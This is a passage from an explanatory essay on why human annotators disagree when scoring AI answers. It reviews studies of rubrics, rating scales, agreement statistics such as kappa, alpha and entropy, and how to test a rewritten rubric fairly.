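Later writing specialists criticized the study for reducing judgment to five factors. Haswell, once one of these critics, cites Bob Broad's charge that it "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. But after reading Diederich's unpublished papers, Haswell concluded that the study was meant to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences. The original abstract supports him on one point, because it denies that the study aimed to make the readers unanimous. The study set out to reveal how grades differ when nobody controls the grading.

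### What a cluster of like-minded annotators can mean

That lack of control limits what the 1961 study can show about rubrics. A reader who graded mainly on ideas might have switched to organization if instructed to, or might have kept rewarding ideas anyway. Similarly, A and B may have taken "quality" to mean accuracy because the rubric didn't define it, in which case a definition would bring them closer to C and D. Or they may believe that an inaccurate answer is worthless however well it reads, and would mark it down under any wording that left them a choice. The correlations and interaction variance would be the same in either case.

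Annotators can also disagree because some know the subject better than others. If A and B know the subject and C and D don't, only A and B will notice that answer 3 gets its facts wrong. All four could be using the same criterion, and a clearer rubric would not help C and D apply it.

Researchers who favor the perspectivist approach tend to assume that clusters reflect real differences between people. Xu and Jurgens describe prediction models that represent each annotator and each item by a list of numbers learned from the data, and treat disagreement as the interaction between the two. Such models can cover thousands of annotators who each scored only a few items. But they will learn a shared misreading of the rubric as readily as a shared value, because both produce predictable patterns in the scores.

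Clustering methods have a similar limitation. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) measures how often each pair of annotators agrees, then uses a standard algorithm to sort them into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups beforehand, so the algorithm will return that many even if the annotators don't form distinct groups. It is safer to form the groups using half of the answers and check whether their members still agree with each other on the other half.

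Grouping people by background avoids this circularity but may explain little. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) measures disagreement about an item as entropy and calculates how much lower it is within groups. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, grouping by gender reduced it by only 2%. Adding ethnicity, age, locality and education to the grouping reduced it considerably more. Some of that further reduction may occur just because the groups are smaller, since a group of one has no disagreement. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the reduction is due to background.

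Annotators' scores on other tasks can help show whether two annotators agree because of their values or because of the rubric's wording. If A and B also side with each other under several other rubrics, some of them precise, a settled preference or shared expertise is the more likely cause. If they agree unusually often only under this rubric, its wording is the more likely cause, unless they learned to use it together.

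## How much annotators differ in existing datasets

Most evaluations collect three to five scores for each answer, too few to measure how widely people disagree about it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 in *Artificial Hivemind*. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, consists of real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For each of 50 requests, they sampled 15 AI answers and collected 25 ratings of every answer's quality from 1 to 5. For ten pairs of answers per request, they also collected 25 judgments of which answer the annotator preferred and how strongly. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

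Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which has a maximum of 2.32 bits on a five-point scale. Entropy was mostly high for the comparisons, and the trend was similar for the ratings. For some pairs of answers, annotators' choices were spread almost evenly over every option, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. High entropy in the ratings doesn't always mean the scores are far apart, because entropy doesn't depend on the distance between them.

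### Model judges on disputed answers

Jiang and colleagues also compared the average human rating of each answer with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The correlations were lower for the answers with the highest entropy than for the whole set. They were also lower when the researchers kept only answers of similar quality by removing those with unusually high or low scores. The researchers conclude that models are less well calibrated to human ratings where people's preferences diverge.

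Part of that drop would occur even if the judge were equally accurate on all answers, because a correlation falls when the range of human averages narrows. If 25 annotators spread evenly over the scale, their average is exactly 3, so the answers with the highest entropy all have averages near the middle. Suppose a judge's score equals the human average plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is 0.89 if the human averages have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.51 if they have a standard deviation of 0.3. Comparing the judge's typical error on disputed and undisputed answers would avoid this problem.

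The smallest high-entropy group also had only 15 of the 750 answers (2%). In a group that small, a correlation can reach 0.5 or -0.5 by chance.

For the comparisons, the researchers measured disagreement differently. They took the number of annotators who preferred the more popular answer, added half the number of ties, divided by the total number of annotators and subtracted the result from 1. A 13–12 split scores 0.48. If all 25 annotators call the pair a tie, it scores 0.50, the highest possible value, even though they agree completely. The "disputed" pairs may therefore include some that people agreed were equally good. The researchers found similar results with other ways of choosing the disputed items, but the narrow range is still a problem.

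When annotators rate two answers equally on average, a reward model may still score one well above the other. Training will then favor that answer, although the annotators as a group did not prefer it.

### Topics

Experts with detailed guidelines also disagree. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected comparisons of long AI-written research reports from 16 experts with at least a master's degree. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports and had to choose one report, with no ties allowed. The guidelines asked them to read both reports in full and suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair.

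Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the professionals in *GDPval*. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Because the researchers randomized the order of the reports, two people choosing blindly would agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.428 (95% interval from 0.412 to 0.444).

Agreement varied by topic. If chance agreement is also one half within each topic, kappa converts directly into a percentage.

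| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Approximate agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

Experts agreed about eight percentage points more often in law than in arts, a smaller difference than it appears from the kappas. Even in law, two experts disagreed on about one pair in four.

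The guidelines named four qualities: whether the report answered the question, and how useful, complete and coherent it was. The researchers set no weights because they wanted to learn how people trade these qualities off. They asked for an overall judgment but also gave a priority order for cases where the qualities conflicted. Suppose one report answers the question slightly better and the other is much more complete. An expert who follows the priority order will choose the first, while one who weighs everything together may choose the second, and both choices are consistent with the guidelines.

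### Criteria

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on software for scoring with rubrics, gives separate agreement figures for six criteria. Its test set, CHARM-100, contains 100 chatbot conversations written by a language model, with a reference label for each criterion. Fifty of the conversations were labeled a second time, using the definitions and scales but without access to the reference labels.

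| Criterion | Scale | Type of kappa | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Four ordered levels | Quadratic | 0.87 |
| Satisfaction | Four ordered levels | Quadratic | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness | Four ordered levels | Quadratic | 0.78 |
| Specificity | Four ordered levels | Quadratic | 0.57 |
| Factual accuracy | Met or not met | Plain | 0.62 |
| Response length | Too brief, too verbose or just right | Plain | 0.51 |

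These kappas measure how well a second reading recovered the reference labels, which were part of the design of the conversations. They don't measure agreement between two independent readers. Rao and Callison-Burch call the exercise an audit of label stability. An answer designed to sound robotic may be easier to recognize than one that happens to sound a little stiff, which could help explain the high kappa for naturalness.

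The two types of kappa also make the criteria hard to compare, since only the quadratic type gives partial credit for near misses. In the full set, 66% of the answers have the label "just right", which raises the agreement expected by chance. If the 50 audited answers had the same mix of labels, the two sets of labels matched on about 75% of answers for length and 85% for factual accuracy. With 50 answers, the margin of error on each kappa is roughly 0.25, so the difference between these two criteria could be chance. The gap between naturalness and specificity is more convincing because it is larger and both figures use the same weighting.

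Factual accuracy has a lower kappa than naturalness. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the disagreements about accuracy typically concerned omissions, which one set of labels counted as factual gaps and the other did not. For length, they report disagreement over the boundary between "just right" and "too brief". Both disagreements are about how much an answer needs to include. Similarly, the three annotators in Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji study disagreed about whether more emojis made a better summary. There is little evidence, but a rubric could address these disagreements directly, for example by specifying which omissions count as errors.

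### Near misses and large gaps

An agreement coefficient doesn't show whether annotators usually differ by one point or occasionally by four. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reported these cases separately. The researchers wrote 90 questions that drew on Korean culture and had 31 AI models answer each one, for a total of 2,790 answers. Fifteen annotators, five of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Two annotators scored each answer, using a rubric and a reference answer written for that question, and had to justify their scores.

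The two scores were identical or one point apart in 83.85% of cases. Two people picking uniformly at random from five scores would be that close 52% of the time. The scores differed by more than two points in 8.36% of cases and by exactly two in the remaining 7.8% or so.

Gaps of three or four points were therefore slightly more common than gaps of two. They should have been much rarer if the annotators had only wavered between neighboring scores, so something else seems to have gone wrong on a small share of answers. Son and colleagues found that many of these large gaps came from annotators who gave several answers the same score after very little time, or who took more than 1,000 seconds over one answer. They suspected negligence or lost concentration. But an annotator may also take a long time because the answer is difficult to check, and two scores can differ widely because only one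 annotator noticed a serious error. Son and colleagues excluded all answers with a gap of more than one point from their later experiments, so they also removed any such cases.

The detailed rubric didn't prevent these gaps. The study can't show how much the rubric helped, because no second group scored the same answers without it.

### Spread in studies of speech

Few papers publish the standard deviation for each item, but two recent studies of AI systems that process speech do. *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) evaluated spoken translations between English and three Nigerian languages, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. For each of the six directions, three bilingual annotators scored 200 or 300 translations from 0 to 100 on accuracy and on pronunciation quality. They later scored the same translations again with the source text in front of them.

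Maltais and colleagues plot the standard deviations of the translation scores and describe them as high. They attribute this to the fine scale and to annotators' different ideas of an acceptable score, and note that the annotators consistently ranked the systems in the same order. Differences in severity, where one annotator gives a translation 60 and another gives it 80, could explain both the spread and the consistent ranking. The ranking is weak evidence of this, though, because some of the systems were so far apart that almost any criterion would have ranked them in the same order. For translations from Hausa to English, the average scores were 99.2, 75.0 and 4.1. Annotators could agree on that ranking and still disagree about which of two translations by the same system was better. Comparing the intraclass correlations for consistency and absolute agreement would show how much of the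 spread was due to severity.

The paper's tables also list standard deviations, the largest about 35 points. These appear to measure how much the annotators' average score varied from one translation to another, not how much the annotators disagreed. A system that translates some sentences perfectly and others terribly will have a large standard deviation even if all three annotators agree on every sentence.

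The second study, *VoxSumm* (Jeon, Maltais and colleagues, 2026), covers short summaries of spoken news articles. In each of ten languages, three bilingual annotators listened to 50 articles and scored several AI systems' summaries from 1 to 5. The survey defined a high-quality summary as "accurate, engaging and informative". An annotator who values accuracy and one who values engagement could both follow this definition and still score a dull but correct summary differently.

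Jeon and colleagues plot the standard deviations separately for each language. With three annotators and whole-number scores, the standard deviation of a summary's scores can take only nine values. The lowest is 0, when all three agree, and the next is 0.58, when one annotator differs from the other two by a point. So one annotator's choice between a 3 and a 4 can move the standard deviation from 0 to 0.58.

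### Why the figures can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up these studies and ask which task produces the most disagreement.

| Study | What people judged | Number of items | Judgments per item | Scale | Reported agreement or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Answers to open-ended requests | 750 | 25 | 1 to 5 | Entropy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Pairs of such answers | 500 | 25 | Preference and its strength | Entropy |
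| Lv and colleagues | Pairs of research reports | 5,651 | 3 | Choice of one report | Fleiss' kappa of 0.428 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Chatbot answers | 50 | Reference label and one new label | Different for each criterion | Kappas from 0.51 to 0.87 |
| Son and colleagues | Answers about Korean culture | 2,790 | 2 | 1 to 5 | 83.85% within one point |
| Maltais and colleagues | Spoken translations | 200 or 300 per direction, scored twice | 3 | 0 to 100 | Standard deviation of each item |
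| Jeon and colleagues | Summaries of spoken news | Summaries of 50 articles per language | 3 | 1 to 5 | Standard deviation of each item |

One obstacle to comparing papers is that their agreement statistics measure different things. For the 24 scores in the invented six-answer table, 39% of score pairs match exactly and 67% are within one point, while alpha is 0.39 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.22. If one paper reported the 67% and another the 0.22, a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that the first panel agreed far more.

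Datasets also use different scales. A standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 covers the same share of the scale as 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, because the second scale spans only four points. But converting the scores doesn't show how people would have used the other scale. If two annotators give a translation 70 and 80, their scores convert to 3.8 and 4.2. On a five-point scale, they might both have chosen 4, which would hide their disagreement. Whether the 10-point difference is meaningful depends on whether the same annotators would repeat it.

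The choice of answers also affects agreement. The models in the Korean study had from 1.3 billion to more than 100 billion parameters, so some answers were probably easy to score. Scores near the ends of a scale also have less room to spread. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, removed reports with obvious errors and kept the two best for each question, because easy comparisons would have taught their model little. Their experts might have agreed much more often if each pair had contained one good report and one bad one.

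Quality checks can make a dataset look more consistent than the original judgments. *HelpSteer2* kept only the three most similar annotations for each answer. Lv and colleagues admitted experts only if they matched the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, reviewed batches in which kappa fell below 0.4, and sent pairs that failed an audit to new annotators. These precautions are sensible for training data, but the published agreement partly reflects the annotators' training and the checks. A team using the same guidelines without them might see more disagreement.

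Comparisons within one study avoid many of these problems. The gap between law and arts was measured with one pool of experts, one task and one statistic. Even so, the pairs in one topic may have been closer in quality than those in the other.

### What the votes leave open

Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for a model trained on the same labels. Their model writes a rubric for each question, and these rubrics identified the preferred report in 65.68% of test pairs. They take the small gap as a sign that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

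But at least two situations would produce the same agreement. In the first, 43% of pairs have an obvious winner and the experts choose at random on the rest. In the second, one report in every pair is better, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. In both cases, two experts agree on 71.4% of pairs and all three agree on 57%. A perfect model would match the majority vote on only 71% of pairs in the first case, but on 92% in the second. The upper limit is correct only if the disagreement is concentrated in pairs where the experts choose at random.

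Researchers can't distinguish these cases with three votes per pair, however many pairs they collect, because for a two-way choice the rate at which two experts agree determines how often all three agree. A fourth vote would help, because the experts would split two against two on 21% of pairs in the first case and 12% in the second.

The cause of the difference between topics is also uncertain. Lv and colleagues describe law and science as more verifiable, and arts and daily life as inherently subjective. That explanation is plausible, but the experts may also have known more about law, or the four qualities in the guidelines may have been easier to apply to legal questions.

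The experts also wrote one to three sentences explaining each choice, and the researchers used these explanations for audits and quality control. The explanations could show whether experts who chose different reports cited different qualities. But people don't always know or report their real reasons, so the explanations alone couldn't establish that the guidelines caused the disagreement. Testing that would require comparable experts to judge the same reports under different guidelines.

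## Experiments that change the rubric or the scale

To show that a rubric causes disagreement, researchers have to change the rubric and keep everything else the same. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) came close to this with hate speech in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, defined briefly as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members. The third answered the same question as the second, but with detailed guidelines.

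| Instructions | Matching pairs of labels | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The share of label pairs that didn't match was 27.5% with the short definition and 6.3% with the detailed guidelines, which is 77% lower. For yes/no labels, the mean per-item variance is half that share, so it was also 77% lower.

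Kappa can change when annotators use the labels in different proportions, but that explains little here. Judging by the two columns of figures, the rarer label made up about 20% of labels in the first two groups and 17% in the group with detailed guidelines, so the guidelines didn't produce agreement by pushing everyone toward one label.

The group with the short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as the group that gave personal opinions. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. If so, an unclear rubric and a real difference in preference can produce a wide spread together, because annotators use their preferences to decide the cases the rubric leaves open. Detailed guidelines can settle those cases without changing anyone's opinion.

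### Surveying opinions or applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* annotation projects from *prescriptive* ones. A descriptive project surveys what annotators believe, so it encourages them to use their own judgment. A prescriptive project asks them to apply the one belief set out in the guidelines and discourages personal judgment. A researcher who studies how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither aim better, but they think a project has to choose one, because otherwise its labels neither represent people's opinions nor apply a rule consistently.

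The aim also determines how to interpret disagreement. In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. In a descriptive project, it may reflect a real difference in beliefs or an error, and a low kappa does not indicate bad data. The rubric in the six-answer example asks only for "quality" and states no aim. The split over answer 2 shows a fault in the rubric if the team wanted to enforce its own idea of quality, but it is a finding about readers if the team wanted to learn what they value.

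The experiment is limited evidence about scores for AI answers, because the texts were short posts by people and the annotators answered yes or no instead of giving a score. The researchers also chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. This doesn't favor any of the groups, because all 60 annotators were new, but the guidelines would have had less disagreement to remove on ordinary posts. The prompt with the detailed guidelines also told annotators to disregard their feelings, while the prompt with the short definition didn't, so some of the improvement may have come from that sentence.

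Other work has found similar results. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a review of research on annotation, cites a 2021 finding by Popović that detailed instructions increased agreement about machine translations. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) compared complete rules, incomplete rules and general standards as instructions for labeling images. The instructions "helped a lot" according to 56% of annotators given complete rules, 40% of those given incomplete rules and 43% of those given general standards. These percentages measure the annotators' impressions rather than their agreement, but like the result for the short definition, they suggest that a partial rule may help no more than a vague one.

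### Judging a summary clause by clause

Researchers can also narrow annotators' choices by breaking one large judgment into many small ones. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 long summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Three annotators scored each summary as a whole for faithfulness, meaning that the source supported its claims. Three annotators also marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the percentage of supported clauses. The researchers put all scores on a 100-point scale and calculated how much the three annotators' scores for a summary varied.

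| Summaries | Standard deviation, whole summary | Standard deviation, clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The spread fell in every row, and Krishna and colleagues recommend clause-by-clause scoring for long summaries. But a smaller standard deviation doesn't prove that the annotators had a clearer shared criterion, because an average of many judgments varies less than a single judgment in any case. If an annotator judges $n$ clauses independently and says yes to each with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the percentage is

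$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 clauses and a 90% chance of a yes on each, this comes to 6.7 points. Annotators who marked clauses at random in this way would agree on which clauses were wrong only by chance, so their kappa would be zero. Yet their scores would vary slightly less than those in the experiment, which varied by 6.8 points.

The real annotators agreed more often than chance would predict. All three gave the same answer on 82% of the clauses about stories (kappa 0.74) and 74% of the clauses about biomedical papers (kappa 0.53). The two figures for stories imply that about 36% of the judgments went to the rarer answer. With that proportion, the average of 20 random judgments would have a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Averaging alone could therefore explain about two-thirds of the drop from 18.5 to 6.8, and real agreement about the clauses would explain the rest. This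 estimate is rough because the number of clauses is a guess based on the length of the summaries, and some summaries had far more errors than others.

A further result in the paper supports the objection. Krishna and colleagues reused their data but kept only a random part of each annotator's clauses. With half of the clauses, the standard deviation rose by 30 to 40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, the whole-summary scores for biomedical papers varied less than the clause-based ones. The people, the instructions and the individual judgments were all the same as before, so the advantage depended partly on how many clauses went into the average. (Each annotator kept different clauses, which also widened the spread.)

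The two methods also used different annotators and scales. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study, whose annotators had helped create the dataset and scored from 1 to 100. For the biomedical papers, three newly hired people used a five-point scale. One step on that scale equals 25 points on a 100-point scale, so if one annotator differs from the other two by one step, the standard deviation is 14 points. The clause annotators had all passed a test in which they looked for planted errors.

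Changing the annotators can affect agreement nearly as much as changing the rubric. In early trials of the same test, crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk reached an accuracy of 62% and a kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience reached 90% and 0.71. That gap in kappa is nearly as large as the one between the short definition and the detailed guidelines in the hate speech experiment.

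A better test would randomly assign comparable annotators to the two methods and compare the intraclass correlation of their summary scores. Averaging random judgments shrinks the differences between summaries as well as the spread of scores within each one, so annotators who judged at random would get a correlation near zero despite their small standard deviation.

Clause-by-clause scoring gives every clause the same weight, so annotators don't have to decide how much a single error should count, as they do when they score a whole summary. This is partly why they agree more closely. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some clauses matter more than others, especially in medicine. If a summary has 20 clauses and one of them gives the wrong dose of a drug, the summary scores 95, although a doctor might consider it useless.

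Yes/no criteria can be unclear too. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), two to four people applied such criteria to students' answers in economics tasks. Alpha ranged from 0.035, for a criterion about the answer's conclusion, to 0.680. The criterion that reached 0.680 in one task had an alpha of only 0.147 in another. Its wording may have suited the first task better, or alpha may be low in the second because nearly all the answers earned the same label.

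### Changing the numbers on the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the scale but kept the criteria the same. They had 12 graduate students score 150 items three times, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, included answers to general questions, news summaries and possibly toxic texts. Each student used the scales in random order, with about a week or more between sessions.

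The researchers report intraclass correlations for the average of all 12 people's scores, and these are high on every scale. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives the value for one annotator, which is more informative about the instructions:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\rho_K}{K-(K-1)\rho_K}$$

For example, an average of 12 people with a correlation of 0.957 implies 0.957/(12 − 11 × 0.957), or 0.65, for one person.

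| Scale | All items, average of 12 | All items, one annotator | General questions, one annotator | News summaries, one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The 0-to-100 scale produced the highest agreement on summaries and the lowest on general questions, but each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so this reversal could be due to chance. The differences between scales are also small compared with the effect of detailed guidelines on hate speech labels, although the two studies used different agreement coefficients.

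The study changed the range of the scale but not the number of options. The students could use decimals on all three scales, so someone who wanted to give 73 out of 100 could give 3.65 out of 5. With only whole numbers from 1 to 5, they would have had to round. A new range also could not resolve a dispute about criteria. For general questions, the instructions named helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity and asked for one overall score without saying how to weigh them, so someone who cares most about correctness and someone who cares most about clarity will differ on any scale.

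Model judges are also sensitive to the scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested five models on three tasks. Changing the scale's format, range or sign moved the models' scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and put roughly 20% of the texts in a different category. Adding a rubric to the prompt didn't reduce the effect.

A team can also change the scale after the annotators have finished. *Multi-SFT* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, used quality labels from A to D. Annotators often chose B for borderline cases, so the researchers merged A and B before calculating agreement. Merging labels makes more scores match, but it doesn't change the annotators' judgments. In the six-answer table, merging 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 raises percent agreement from 39% to 56%. Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.22 because chance agreement rises too. The panel still splits two against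 two on answers 2 and 3.

### Rescoring the annotators' explanations

Annotators who notice the same fault may still score it differently. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, tried to correct for this with a rubric that they wrote after the annotators had finished. Eight crowd workers had judged whether AI models' answers to questions about news articles were complete. Five of them judged each answer, choosing from "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" and "missing all", and explained their choices in writing. GPT-4 then used the new rubric to convert each label and explanation to a score from 0 to 100. The rubric took off 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one.

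To check the conversion, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 8.1 points with the rubric and 12.9 without it. A conversion that gave each label a fixed number of points and ignored the explanations was off by 10.1. GPT-4 therefore needed the rubric to do better than the fixed conversion, even though it could read the explanations.

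The rescoring barely changed agreement between the crowd workers. The average correlation between two workers' rankings was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues favor the interpretation that the workers disagreed about what was missing, not just about which label to use, and they wanted to preserve such differences. But the method could do little to increase agreement, because it left the labels "complete" and "missing all" unchanged, and these made up 85% of judgments. GPT-4's prompt also included the original label. If two workers described the same omission but one called it minor and the other major, the rubric's separate score ranges for those labels would tend to keep their scores apart.

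The experts' scores show where the new rubric was unclear. Depending on the pair of experts, scores differed by an average of 4 to 6 points for explanations labeled "missing minor" and 13 to 22 points for those labeled "missing major". The rubric set a maximum deduction for minor omissions but only a minimum for major ones, so the experts had to decide how much more to deduct. Some explanations of major omissions may also have been harder to interpret.

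This method costs much less than a new round of annotation, but it can't replace one, because annotators write their explanations with the rubric they were given in mind. If that rubric didn't ask about sources, for instance, an annotator may have noticed an invented citation but not mentioned it, and a later rubric can't recover that observation.

### Why agreement is not validity

A rubric that scored answers by word count would eliminate disagreement. Every per-item standard deviation would be zero, and alpha would be 1 as long as the answers differed in length. But the scores wouldn't measure quality. In the six-answer example, the annotators would no longer disagree about answers 2 and 3, but if the two were equally long, the accurate one would get the same score as the inaccurate one.

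A rubric is *valid* if its scores measure what the team wants to know. Agreement is evidence that annotators apply the same criterion, but that criterion can be the wrong one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example. The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of AI answers, each labeled with the answer that people preferred, and a list of yes/no requirements that experts wrote for each request. Two people judged 100 of the pairs, once with the experts' rubrics and once with rubrics that Google's Gemini model wrote. They chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's. Choosing at random would give 50%.

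Some of the AI-written rubrics in the paper are precise but check the wrong thing. One user asked how much 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The experts' rubric required a request for the rate. The AI-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer based on an assumed rate of 3% and penalized a request for the actual rate. Careful annotators can easily agree on whether a sum is correct, so they would agree closely under a rule like this even though it favors the worse answer.

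The researchers had another AI model rate individual rules written by AI and by experts. It found that 12.8% of the AI-written rules allowed no variation, such as rules about exact wording or format, compared with 7.7% of the experts' rules. It rated 17.9% of the AI-written rules as irrelevant to the request, compared with 10.1% of the experts'. A team that chose its rubric by annotator agreement alone might prefer the more rigid rules, because they leave less to judgment.

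Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two people agreed, and their accuracy narrows it down much in only one of the two conditions. If their average accuracy was 92%, they must have chosen the same answer on at least 84% of the pairs. If it was 61%, they could have agreed on anything from 22% to 100%. The benchmark also overrepresents pairs in which the worse answer looks more impressive, for example because it is longer or better formatted, so the gap between the two kinds of rubric is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

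A shared hint can raise agreement in the same misleading way. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looked for undisclosed advertising in social media posts, with or without explanations written by ChatGPT. The explanations increased agreement, and alpha rose by about 40% even for the pair of annotators who agreed least. The explanations may have drawn attention to real signs of advertising, but annotators would also have agreed if they had all trusted a wrong explanation.

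To check validity, a team needs evidence other than agreement among the annotators, such as results from planted errors. Krishna and colleagues changed names or reversed the meaning in 50 clauses, mixed them with 50 unaltered ones and counted how often annotators judged the clauses correctly. Planting errors works for accuracy, where the team knows the right answer, but not for qualities such as tone. For advice or instructions, the team could check whether people who followed the higher-scoring answers did better.

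Validity also depends on how the team will use the scores. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes research by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators judged the same material differently when they knew how others would use their labels, for example to penalize people for breaking a dress code. If a rubric doesn't state its purpose, annotators may assume different ones.

### A fair test of a rewritten rubric

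Many rubrics need rewriting. *Thomson* (2026), a paper that includes advice on expert annotation, cites an analysis of human evaluation guidelines from major language-technology venues. The analysis found that 77% of the guidelines had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, including ambiguous definitions and unclear rating scales. The usual way to test a new version is to measure agreement before and after the change, but this can't separate the effect of the new wording from the effects of everything else that happened in between.

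*Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) has the usual design. Two annotators with English teaching experience annotated three batches of learners' errors. After the first batch, the researchers rewrote the guidelines on which words to highlight, and agreement on this rose sharply. But the annotators had also gained practice and discussed their disagreements between batches, so they may have reached an understanding that isn't in the written guidelines and that a third person wouldn't share.

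Agreement can also rise without any change in the rubric. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators went over their own answers a second time. Alpha rose from 0.819 to 0.892 for ratings of film reviews and from 0.685 to 0.731 on another task. If a team had introduced a new rubric between the two passes, it could easily have credited the rubric with the improvement.

Testing with experienced annotators has a similar weakness. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators had an AC<sub>1</sub> of 0.62 in one round when they judged whether texts expressed stigma. When a new annotator joined two returning ones, the newcomer's agreement with them was only 0.08 and 0.11. The returning annotators may have relied on conventions they never wrote down, although a single newcomer could also have been careless.

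A fair test of new wording randomly assigns new annotators to the old or the new rubric. Both groups score the same answers on the same scale, in random order, and nobody discusses the answers until everyone has finished, so that only the wording differs. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), a follow-up study produced a Fleiss' kappa of just 0.135 on 30 items. The researchers suspect that the annotators' brief instructions were partly responsible. But the follow-up also hid an AI judge's verdicts from the annotators and used a different selection of items, so comparing it with the earlier study can't show how much the instructions mattered.

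The answers should include those that annotators disputed most under the old rubric and a random sample of unflagged answers. Suppose a team takes 50 of each and gets these mean per-item variances (the figures are invented).

| Answers | First round, old rubric | New annotators, old rubric | New annotators, new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most disputed | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 50 unflagged | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

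A before-and-after comparison of the disputed answers would show the variance fall by 1.8. But rescoring with the old rubric also lowers it by 1.0, through regression to the mean, so the new wording accounts for only 0.8. On the unflagged answers, the variance is 0.3 higher with the new rubric than with the old one, which a team that rescored only the disputed answers would miss. The new wording may have created new disagreements. For example, a rule such as "deduct a point for each important omission" can settle a disagreement about one answer but cause disagreements about what counts as important in many others.

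In most evaluations the unflagged answers far outnumber the disputed ones, so the two rows need to be weighted by their share of the answers. If the 50 disputed answers came from a set of 1,000, the new rubric would lower the average variance by 0.8 on 5% of the answers and raise it by 0.3 on the other 95%. Overall, the average variance would rise by about 0.25, because the rewrite would have made the rubric clearer for the disputed answers but less clear for the rest.

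Each group also needs enough annotators, because scoring more answers doesn't reduce the influence of one unusual annotator. In a group of $k$ annotators, each person belongs to $2/k$ of the pairs, so one unusual annotator affects half of the pairs in a group of four but only a tenth in a group of 20.

A *permutation test* shows whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The team pools the annotators, divides them into two groups in every possible way and recalculates the difference in mean variance each time. If few of the divisions produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. There are 184,756 divisions with ten annotators per group but only 20 with three, so with three even the largest possible effect would occur by chance one time in 20.

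The team should also calculate the variance that remains after removing each annotator's severity. If the new rubric reduces the total variance but not the remaining variance, it has brought harsh and lenient annotators closer together, perhaps by describing each score more precisely. If it reduces the remaining variance, annotators now rank the answers more similarly, which a clearer criterion should achieve.

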